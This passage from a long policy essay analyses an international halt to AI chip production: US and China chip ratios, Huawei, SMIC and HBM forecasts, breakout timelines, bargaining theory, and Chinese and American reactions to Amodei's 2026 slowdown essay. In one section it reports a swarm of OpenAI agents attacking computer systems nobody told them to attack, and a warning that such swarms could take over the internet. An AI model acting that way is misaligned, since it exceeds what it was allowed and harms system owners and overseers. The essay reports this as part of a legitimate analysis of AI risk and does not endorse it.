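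However, the benefits may not grow in proportion to the number of chips. Governments and companies tend to do the most valuable work first, and once a model has found a flaw, running a thousand more copies to find it again adds nothing. A government can also give its armed forces a larger share of its chips. If Beijing gave half of its 1 million chips to military and intelligence work and Washington gave 5% of its 10 million, each would have 500,000 chips for that work, though Beijing would have fewer left for its economy. Finally, China's H20s make the gap in capacity to run models smaller than the gap in arithmetic capacity.

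### Experiments that improve algorithms

A halt in chip production would not by itself stop researchers from using existing chips to try out new ways of training models. The AI Futures Project estimates, partly from interviews and surveys, that ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as fast, a little below the 3.2 times implied by Gan's square-root assumption.

Even if American research moved only three times as fast as Chinese research, the American lead in AI could grow substantially during a halt. Suppose Chinese research raises the amount of useful training per chip by 30% a year, and American research makes three years of that progress every year, a factor of 1.3^3, or about 2.2. After three years, each Chinese chip does about 2.2 times as much useful training as at the start, and each American chip about 11 times as much. The halt has kept the chip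 ratio at 10 to 1, but the ratio of useful compute has grown to nearly 50 to 1.

The example assumes that American researchers keep every discovery secret. In Gan's baseline scenario, the follower closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month by absorbing ideas from the leader, and this accounts for 81% of its progress at first. That percentage follows from two assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project, a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. If ideas spread this easily, the leader's extra experiments also help its rival.

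### Breakout

Chips matter most directly if the agreement fails. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the Plan A scenario's writers, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. It calls the chips that exist at that point "dry tinder" because they would speed up a renewed race. A production halt would at least keep their number from growing, but the side with more chips when the halt began would also start the renewed race with more.

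Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much the chip ratio affects a breakout by the weaker side. In each case below, a follower six months behind resumes development in secret while the leader stays paused. Gan varies the speed of the follower's own research relative to the leader's. On the square-root assumption, a follower with one-fourth of the chips works half as fast, so squaring the relative speed gives the chip ratio. This assumes that both sides devote the same share of their chips to research and use them equally well.

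| Follower's own research speed (leader = 1) | Corresponding chip ratio | Months needed to catch the paused leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 58 to 1 | 12.0 |
| 0.27 | 14 to 1 | 9.1 |
| 0.42 | 6 to 1 | 7.6 |
| 0.71 | 2 to 1 | 6.0 |
| 1.00 | 1 to 1 | 4.4 |

Published estimates put the American advantage between 7 to 1 and 12 to 1, which falls between the second and third rows. The United States would therefore have about eight or nine months to notice a Chinese breakout and respond. This estimate is rough because when Gan raises the follower's own research speed, the model also reduces how much the follower learns from the leader.

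These response times shrink if both sides keep adding chips. At Gan's assumed growth rate, after two years of a pause, the 9.1 months in the second row would fall to 3.6 and the 7.6 months in the third row would fall to 2.6. A universal halt would preserve each government's time to react by locking in the size of both stocks and the ratio between them. This gives both governments a reason to want it.

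The leader might recover even from a successful breakout. In one of Gan's runs, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause, and the leader never responds. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen models, but after the pause ends, the leader reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody left to copy and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would be stronger than this one, so the leader could not count on the same result.

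If Washington broke out of the agreement instead, it would start with both the better models and most of the chips, and Beijing would have little prospect of catching up. Gan represents part of this imbalance as the share of control over the future that each country would expect to win if the agreement gave way to a race. The agreement preserves those shares, so a follower that expects a small one gains less from complying and is more tempted to cheat. Deterring it then takes more monitoring, and the agreement is worth the extra monitoring only if the leader has more time to respond. The leader needs at least 6.9 months if the countries expect equal shares, 8.9 months if it expects 55%, and 11.2 months if it expects 60%.

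With chip stocks frozen and a response time of eight or nine months, an agreement could survive in the first case, would be marginal in the second and would fail in the third. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the exact thresholds mean little. But the lock-in argument rests on the same logic, that the more a country's chips would matter in a renewed race, the less the weaker side has to gain from preserving the current division of chips.

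### When a gap in chips matters less

If governments also banned large training runs, a country could not legally use its extra chips to build a stronger model. Under the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, about 1,200 H100s running at half their peak speed could perform the largest permitted run in ten days. China has more than a thousand times that many. The restrictions on research in the same proposal would also narrow the advantage that extra chips give in experiments, if inspectors could enforce them. But the country would still have its extra chips if the agreement collapsed.

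Another objection is that both countries may already have enough chips to be dangerous. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 GPUs, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and China had an estimated 70 times as many chips at the end of 2025, or 1.8 million H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a state could link several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each for a secret training run, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centers. Even a small diversion could be enough. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert 0.5% of the world's compute, which would be 100,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025.

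The strength of this objection depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows. CSIS also cites expert estimates that a single leading model could require millions of chips by 2030. If so, the United States would have enough and China might not, so the ratio would matter a great deal. Better algorithms would lower the requirement over time until both countries could meet it.

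The importance of a lead in chips also depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. A government that expects to control one has reason to want to build it before its rival does, and a 10 to 1 advantage in chips would improve its chances. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it. If Chinese and American leaders came to agree, the chip ratio would matter much less to both, though it would still affect their economies and ordinary military power while the halt lasted.

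## Whether China would gain or lose ground without a halt

Premise 4 of the lock-in argument is that China would do better without a halt. Whether that is true depends on which years Beijing looks at. Most forecasts for the next few years show the American lead in chips growing. Forecasts for the 2030s, when a Chinese recovery would have to come, are much less certain.

### Huawei's output beside Nvidia's

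Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about four to one. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, the forecast gap is wider in H100-equivalents, at 23 million for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei. That is 26 to 1, well above the ratio between the existing stocks. At the end of Epoch's range most favorable to Huawei, Huawei's output would be 6% of Nvidia's, or about 17 to 1.

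Huawei and Nvidia don't design all of their countries' AI chips. Epoch assumes that Huawei supplies about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, so all Chinese designers together would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The Nvidia figure leaves out the TPUs that Google designs for itself. Google's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025 was already more than four times China's estimated 2026 production.

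At the end of 2025, Americans owned 15 million H100-equivalents and China owned 1.8 million, a ratio of 8.3 to 1. If Americans buy three-quarters of Nvidia's 2026 output and China adds only its own chips, these figures imply totals of roughly 32 million and 2.9 million, which would raise the ratio to 11 to 1. To hold the ratio at 8.3, China would need about another million H100-equivalents from smuggling and licensed imports, more than Epoch's median estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025.

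China's prospects therefore depend heavily on imports. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites IFP's projections that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if smuggling stopped, ten times as much if it continued at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington let Nvidia sell China its better chips. In the last case, China would gain ground quickly without a halt and have little reason to want one.

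In December 2025, CFR made the best-known forecast of a widening gap. In its median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, while Nvidia's output grows by half each year from 4.5 million. Huawei's computing power falls to 1% of Nvidia's by 2027. In a second, deliberately aggressive case, CFR doubles all the Huawei figures, and the percentage still falls from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

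Huawei has since exceeded CFR's median case. Epoch estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025, matching CFR's aggressive case, and forecasts 2026 output halfway between the two cases. But the total computing power of Huawei's chips is still about 4% of Nvidia's, so CFR was roughly right about computing power even though it underestimated the number of chips.

### Why Huawei's chips are slower

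By Epoch's figures, the most powerful version of Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. CFR calculated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

The main cause is manufacturing. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimeter, and SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million. TSMC plans much finer processes for 2028 and 2029. Epoch expects SMIC's next process to raise density by only about 20%, and TSMC to keep a lead of roughly two to one through 2030.

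SMIC also loses more of its output to defects. Defects scatter evenly across a wafer, so the chance that a die (a single piece of silicon) has none falls exponentially as the die gets larger. Huawei built the Ascend 950 from two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, down from about 665 in the previous model. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank the dies because the new ones depend much more on SMIC, whereas TSMC had made many of the earlier ones. SMIC is also slower. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC.

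SMIC ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and sold 21% more wafers than a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial news report *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (凤凰网, 2026). But these totals cover every kind of chip. Ma's *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive credited AI with the growth, but gave specialty memory, controllers and the BCD chips used for power management as examples. SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below is a better guide to its production of AI accelerators. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that this capacity would be 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, well above the 20,000 at most that it estimated Huawei would need for its Ascend dies.

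### The memory shortage

Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks of chips. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks from abroad before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Huawei chips Epoch forecasts for that year, only 240,000 would use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 would use a slower kind of memory, and the rest would rely on stockpiled or smuggled parts.

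Once the stockpile is gone, output depends mostly on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of memory. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company is going ahead even though only 20% to 30% of the HBM3E it makes works. CXMT would probably wait for higher yields if it had a better alternative.

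Chinese memory output should still rise fast. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and that this falls to 11 times by 2028. But Nvidia also gets 2.7 times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory in 2026, and 9 times as much in 2028. Together, these ratios put Nvidia's output of computing power at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei therefore gains on Nvidia using only Chinese parts, but it still makes only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

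China does slightly better when output is measured by memory speed, which is often the right measure for running finished models. By that measure, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Smuggled memory could add more. But Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of over $40 billion, its computing output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

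### Forecasts that the gap will close

Some forecasts are more hopeful for China, though few quantify the gap in total computing power. The industry observers whom Ma cites in the Global Times expect much bigger breakthroughs in Chinese semiconductors over the next three years, as design, equipment, packaging and materials improve together. *Escape Velocity*, a report by the consultancy Futurum, puts China one generation behind in HBM, "one cycle, not one decade," and says it could have a chance to catch up in 2028, when the report expects the memory market to turn. Epoch puts the gap at two generations. Under either estimate, matching a rival's type of memory is easier than matching its output.

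Chinese suppliers could take nearly all of their home market for AI chips while China still falls further behind American buyers. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that Chinese suppliers will have 86% of a $67 billion home market in 2030. That would be about $58 billion, up from $21 billion in 2026, or growth of about 29% a year. But CFR cites a Goldman Sachs projection that by 2027 American cloud companies will invest nine times as much in AI data centers as Chinese ones. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* also describes a widening gap between China's demand for computing power and its supply.

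Huawei has been running ahead of its own schedule. In September 2026 it announced the Ascend 960DT for the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). CFR had expected no Huawei chip better than Nvidia's H200 before the end of 2027, so part of its forecast is already out of date. Huawei also says that its largest systems can link up to a million processors, which would help it make up for weak chips by using more of them. But this depends on producing enough chips, and the company admitted it could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

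Huawei's longer-term plan relies on stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It aims to reach the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031 without EUV machines. Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) reports that analysts warn the density figures may be inflated and that heat, yields and design software remain problems. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said of the timeline, "We shouldn't believe it until we see it," in The Daily Upside's *Huawei’s Chip Plans*.

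Huawei is stacking phone processors first because smaller dies are more likely to be free of defects. Epoch calculates that if 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone dies are good, the same defect rate leaves only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies good. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work, compared with about 1% of the large ones. Epoch expects Huawei's first stacked Ascend AI chip in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked chip.

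A Chinese EUV machine would change the outlook more. CSIS mentioned reports that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed for volume production by 2027. Epoch thinks Chinese machines are unlikely to be ready before 2030. In the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one participant thought China had a very serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, partly because it might have mastered EUV by then.

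In Epoch's optimistic case for Chinese memory, China's output of HBM wafers rises 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is about a seventh of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but far above the 4% of 2026. Around that point, new chips could start to lower the ratio.

### The "manageable gap"

Harpaz thinks the weaker side has the most to gain from a freeze. China is behind in AI chips, and a mutual freeze "locks in a manageable gap" before it becomes unmanageable. Harpaz calls this standard arms-control logic.

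The near-term forecasts support Harpaz. In 2026 a universal halt would have deprived China of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own production and Nvidia's customers of 23 million. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold lead in compute with one to two years of progress, a gap that a Chinese government might well consider manageable.

CSIS's analysis of export controls gives another reason to think China would lose ground without a halt. China does not need as many chips as the United States, only enough in one place for a single laboratory to keep up, and CSIS thought it could already match the largest American training clusters of about 100,000 processors. By 2030, however, one leading model may need millions. A halt that stopped the largest clusters from growing would let China keep competing at a scale it can manage.

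But Beijing would have to believe the forecasts. CFR published its numbers to argue for keeping export controls, and a Chinese official could easily read them as advocacy. Officials also have reason to doubt the forecasts because SMIC reached 7 nanometers in 2022 with equipment that most experts thought could not do it.

### The catch-up argument

A post on an online forum for effective altruists takes the opposite view, arguing that Chinese leaders are no more likely than American leaders to accept a subordinate position in AI. In 1990 China trailed in almost every technology, and it now leads in several, so its leaders have reason to expect to do the same in AI. China's official history also attributes a century of humiliation by foreign powers to technological backwardness. The author doubts that catching up would take more than a decade, and concludes that China would sign a deal only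 if it set the same ceiling for both countries.

The author offers this thesis tentatively, and the evidence for it is mostly historical. CSIS adds examples of Chinese companies that skipped a technology others had mastered, such as BYD, which succeeded in electric cars without a strong record in combustion engines. Chipmaking may be harder to skip, because each generation of machines builds on the last. But the argument is about what Chinese leaders expect, and they may expect success even if their engineers can't deliver it.

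Their spending fits that expectation. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that Beijing would keep pursuing self-reliance even if Washington sold it more chips, because the leadership does not want the country's security to depend on its main adversary. A universal halt would stop Chinese AI chip production before that investment paid off.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a more specific plan, which some observers call "fast follow." China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production. Meanwhile, it would accept somewhat weaker models and use smuggled chips and stolen research to keep its lag to one or two years instead of four or five. It would try to win by deploying AI faster than the United States in factories, robots and drones. This account matches what China visibly does, but Alexander says it comes mostly from private conversations, so it is weak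 evidence of official policy.

A halt would stop the buildup of chips that this plan's ten-year goal depends on. But it would help the other half of the plan, because slower growth of American models would give China more time to use its strength in manufacturing and hardware.

### When the paths cross

Harpaz and the forum author could both be right, but about different years. Suppose there are 10 million American chips and 1 million Chinese ones. For three years, the American stock grows 2.2-fold a year and the Chinese stock 1.8-fold. Then American growth slows to 1.5-fold a year and Chinese growth rises to 2.5-fold.

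In the first phase, the US-to-China ratio grows each year by a factor of 2.2/1.8, or about 1.22, so after three years it is 10 × 1.22³, or about 18 to 1. In the second phase, it is multiplied each year by 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. Counting from the start of the first phase, the ratio returns to 10 to 1 after 4.2 years and reaches parity after 8.7 years. If the first phase starts in December 2026, China is worse off than under a freeze until early 2031 and better off afterwards, and it catches up with the US in the second half of 2035.

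The first phase is close to the forecasts. In the projection for 2026, the American stock grows about 2.1-fold, while China's grows 1.6-fold without imports and 2.2-fold with an extra million chips.

The second phase is easier for China. In its first year China has to add 8.7 million chips, fewer than Huawei alone would make in Epoch's optimistic case for 2030. But this phase also requires that the United States add only 53 million that year, about half of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. American growth would have to slow sharply, perhaps because investors lost patience or electricity ran short. CFR considers China at least equal to the United States in generating electricity, so a power shortage could well slow the Americans first. At parity each country has about 1.1 billion H100-equivalents, which would need roughly 1,200 gigawatts at the efficiency of OpenAI's data centers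 in 2025. Both countries would therefore need far more efficient chips, and SMIC is badly placed to make them.

A higher ratio of American to Chinese chips is also easier for China to reduce. At 18 to 1, the ratio falls if China makes more than one chip for every 18 the Americans add. If Huawei made 15 million chips in a year, the American side would have to add 270 million to keep the ratio at 18 to 1.

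Small changes in the assumptions move the date of parity by years.

| Assumptions | Highest ratio | Years until the ratio is back at 10 to 1 | Years until parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18 to 1 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| The first phase lasts five years | 27 to 1 | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| China grows 2-fold a year in the second phase | 18 to 1 | 5.1 | 13.1 |
| Both changes | 27 to 1 | 8.5 | 16.5 |

In every row, China spends at least four years worse off than it would have been under a freeze. In the last row, it takes more than 16 years to reach parity, well beyond the ten-year plan Alexander describes.

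### If decisive AI comes first

Whether a halt would help China depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to settle the contest between the two countries. If that happens in year three without a halt, China would be behind 18 to 1 and would have been better off with one. By year six the ratio would be about 4 to 1, and a halt would have left China worse off.

Beijing does not know when decisive AI will arrive. If it expects the date to be either year three or year six, and gives a percentage change in the ratio equal weight in both directions, it would prefer the freeze if it puts the chance of year three above about 61%. If the later date is the year of parity, the threshold rises to 79%.

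Some forecasts of AI progress put the important events early. In the run described earlier, the AI Futures Project's model projected that AI would automate coding in 2030 if compute kept growing, shortly before the crossing point in the example. A government that accepted such a forecast should find a freeze attractive. But according to Alexander, most people in China's leadership and industry do not really believe in superintelligence, or they would worry more about being one or two years behind. If AI is an ordinary technology that spreads over decades, a country's position in 2035 or 2040 is what matters, and a freeze looks unattractive.

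So Beijing is most likely to accept a halt if it comes to share the beliefs of its proponents. The same beliefs could make Washington less willing. If the US government expected decisive AI by 2030, and expected to control it, accepting a halt would mean giving up a lead that was about to grow.

The length of the halt also matters. If it ends after three years and both sides resume where they left off, it will only have delayed China's recovery. China might resume in a stronger position, because some proposals would let fabs keep making phone processors. Huawei is using phone chips to develop LogicFolding, and SMIC could use them to improve its yields. China could then come out of the halt with better factories and skip part of the phase in which it loses ground. TSMC would also improve, but it is closer to the limits of the technology.

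### Fear of losing control

The crossing point matters less to a government that fears uncontrolled AI more than coming second. In an invented example, suppose China values the outcome of a race at 50 on average, counting its chance of catching up, and values a permanent 10 to 1 disadvantage under a halt at 40. Without any risk of catastrophe, it would race. Now suppose the race could end in a catastrophe worth zero to everyone, and a halt would remove that risk. At a 20% risk, the race is worth 0.8 × 50, or 40, and China is indifferent. At any higher risk, it prefers the halt.

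A production halt would probably not remove the danger, because existing chips would still be running. If it only halved the risk, China would need to believe that a race had more than a 33% chance of ending in catastrophe before it preferred the halt. An agreement that also limited training on existing chips would therefore be easier to justify to a Chinese government that expected to catch up.

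Harpaz expects the Communist Party to strongly fear a superintelligence that nobody controls. The party has disciplined large companies such as Ant Group and Didi when they threatened its authority, and an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten it much more. But this is a guess about the party's priorities, and a government that hated losing control might decide it needed its own powerful AI for protection.

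### Relative gains and hard bargaining

Political scientists distinguish absolute gains, which leave a country better off than before, from relative gains, which leave it better off compared with a rival. A halt that made catastrophe less likely would be an absolute gain for both countries. The ratio of US to Chinese chips measures only relative gains, because any change in it that favors one country comes at the other's expense.

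States pay most attention to relative gains when a rival could later use its advantage against them. They also care more when there are only two main players, because they cannot offset a loss to one rival with gains over others. Both conditions hold for AI chips. China could therefore reject a halt that made it safer, on the grounds that a frozen 10 to 1 lead would help the United States in a future crisis. The United States could also reject a halt if it expected its lead to grow to 18 to 1 without one.

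A long agreement makes this problem worse. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998 that states that want to cooperate must first agree on terms and then enforce them. Enforcement is easier when both expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats now loses many years of benefits. But a long future also makes better terms more valuable, so each side has more reason to hold out for them. Fearon modeled the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both sides and each hopes that the other will give in first.

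Suppose a better chip ratio would gain China one unit of benefit a year, and China loses one unit for each year without an agreement. If the halt lasts two years, China would lose more than it could gain by holding out for longer than that. If the halt lasts 20 years, China could rationally hold out for much longer. Harpaz wants a halt that ends once certain safety conditions are met, which could take any number of years, while Yudkowsky and Soares want one that lasts for decades. A halt lasting decades would be worth more if it worked, and governments would bargain harder over its terms.

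The forecasts also affect which side benefits from waiting. In the crossing example, delaying a halt worsens China's position each year until the end of 2029, and America's each year after that. Beijing would therefore be under the most pressure to accept an unequal freeze in the next three years, when Washington would have the least reason to offer a generous one. By the early 2030s their positions could be reversed. A short halt with a fixed renewal date would lower the stakes of the first negotiation, but both governments would know they would be arguing about the ratio again within a few years.

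## How Beijing and Washington have answered proposals to slow AI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down while the United States kept advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China. Officials in Beijing and Washington responded within days. Their responses bear on premise 4 of the lock-in argument, which concerns what China would prefer, although Amodei had not proposed a halt to chip production.

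### What Amodei asked for

In January 2026 Amodei thought that slowing AI was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*). By September he had changed his mind, alarmed by two developments. AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

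Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

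As part of the plan, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In the simplified chip count used earlier, Chinese developers rent 1 million H100-equivalents abroad. Cutting off those rentals, which a production halt would not do, would raise the US-to-Chinese ratio by use from 5 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

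Amodei openly aimed to widen the American lead. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as expecting the measures to widen it significantly over the next three to five years. He also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

These two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) summarizes Amodei's rule as saying that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China. If that lead is six months, as in Gan's model, American companies could slow down by six months at most, but Amodei wanted a delay of a year or two. A delay that long would require either a longer lead or a slowdown in China too. Amodei asked for both, but a longer American lead makes it harder to get China to slow down.

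### The Chinese ministries and the state press

The Chinese foreign ministry answered on September 14, two days after the essay appeared. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). In the reported remarks, he neither accepted nor ruled out a slower pace.

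The commerce ministry was harsher. According to Stan, it called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI." Stan adds that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. That criticism is only partly fair. Amodei does not speak for the US government, and officials in Washington rejected his call to slow down. But the US already restricted chip sales to China, and he was asking Washington to keep and tighten those restrictions.

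Most of the detailed Chinese criticism came from Global Times interviews. The newspaper belongs to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main paper, so its choice of experts shows what the state press wanted to emphasize and is a poor guide to what Chinese researchers generally think. The telecom commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking cooperation with China while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said a company gains influence and a higher valuation when the public sees it as strategic infrastructure.

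Scholars writing outside the state press have made a milder version of the commercial argument. A commentary from Fudan University on an earlier policy essay by Amodei treats his proposals both as recommendations and as a way to strengthen Anthropic's position. Some Americans are equally suspicious, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said Amodei was making the case for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic.

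The commercial argument would be weaker against a production halt proposed by a nonprofit such as MIRI, which sells no models. It would still have some force, because a halt favors companies that already own chips. Chinese officials might also dislike a halt because of its effect on open models. President Xi Jinping has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI, and Harpaz expects a halt to hurt open-source developers more than large laboratories.

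Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst and another of the newspaper's experts, told Qi that when you are ahead and staying there gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down." His point applies almost unchanged to a production halt. It is close to the lock-in argument, and it does not depend on what Amodei stood to gain.

Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down. On November 30 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had also slowed its internal development (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). These announcements count against Ma's prediction, but six weeks is a short delay. Anthropic also used part of it to protect its model weights from theft, which protects its business too.

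### Washington's answer

American officials rejected the slowdown for nearly the opposite reason. On September 13 President Trump played down calls for the government to intervene, said the United States was leading China, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins." Two days later House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they create, but he also thought it was important to stay ahead.

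Amodei had already conceded much of this, writing that he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He also told CBS that his plan's toughest dilemma was what to do if China did not slow down. So he and the officials disagreed about how fast the United States had to go to stay ahead. The Chinese experts who saw little difference between the two American positions were right on that narrow point.

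Several American researchers think that officials exaggerate how much of its lead over China the United States would lose in a slowdown. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train some of their models on the outputs of better American models, a practice called distillation, and they might steal American algorithms. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy.

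Parrack argues instead that the main American advantage over China is computing power, not a few months' lead in research, and that this advantage will matter more as AI improves. The United States might therefore lose little if frontier AI development slowed. Parrack also considers that this could go wrong if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips for one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

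The argument that the United States can safely slow down because it has far more chips reassures Americans, but it would worry Beijing for the same reason. A Chinese official would have good reason to ask what would happen to those chips.

### How both complaints can be right

Johnson and Xiang worried about different slowdowns. The table compares four policies, assuming that American companies are six months ahead and that, without restrictions, each country would make 24 months of progress in the next two years.

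| Policy over two years | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side slows | 24 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Only American companies slow, by a quarter | 18 months | 24 months | None |
| American companies slow by a quarter, and chip controls halve China's speed | 18 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Both countries slow by a quarter | 18 months | 18 months | 6 months |

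If only American companies slow down, China catches up, as Johnson feared. If Washington also imposes effective chip controls, the American lead doubles despite the slowdown, which is what Xiang objected to. The numbers are invented, and halving China's speed is a strong assumption.

The United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down alone if China were copying American ideas. If half of China's progress came from those ideas, and that half also slowed by a quarter, China would make 21 months of progress instead of 24. The American lead would shrink to three months rather than vanish.

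Ma's complaint still applies to an equal slowdown, because it preserves the six-month lead. How much that matters depends on what the two sides freeze. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which found that the best American and Chinese models differed by only 2.7% in overall performance. Freezing models at their present level would leave China almost even by that measure, while freezing chips would leave it behind by between 7 to 1 and 12 to 1. Beijing would probably find a limit on models easier to accept than a halt to chip production.

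A growing American lead could be more dangerous than a fixed one. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Chip controls that widened the lead would give Beijing more reason to act. A universal halt would at least stop new production from widening the gap in chips.

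Bauschard also finds Amodei's reasoning inconsistent. Amodei warns in his discussion of safety that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that its government could use the same systems to dominate democracies militarily. The two fears are compatible if nobody knows which outcome is more likely, and Amodei does mention both for China. But they support different policies. If losing control of AI is the main problem, each government should want the other to slow down safely, and a growing American lead does little to bring that about.

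### "Development is paramount"

At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back over one concern or another. Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. The South China Morning Post reported the remarks in English, and Faisal summarizes its report.

Gao's position is more discouraging for a production halt than the ministries' statements are. The ministries attacked American motives, and a fairer proposal might meet that objection. Gao opposed restrictions that get in the way of AI development in general, and would limit only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own goals. A halt on chip production would prevent every use of the chips that would have been made, including medical research and ordinary business software, so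 it conflicts with his position even if both countries accept identical terms. Using chips held elsewhere might reduce the harm to Chinese developers, but China would still have to shut down production that its government has spent years building up.

Other speakers at the forum were closer to Gao's position than to Amodei's, though their emphasis differed. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not a few chief executives. He compared AI to civil aviation, where companies keep innovating under strict safety rules; in that comparison, a production halt would be like closing the aircraft factories.

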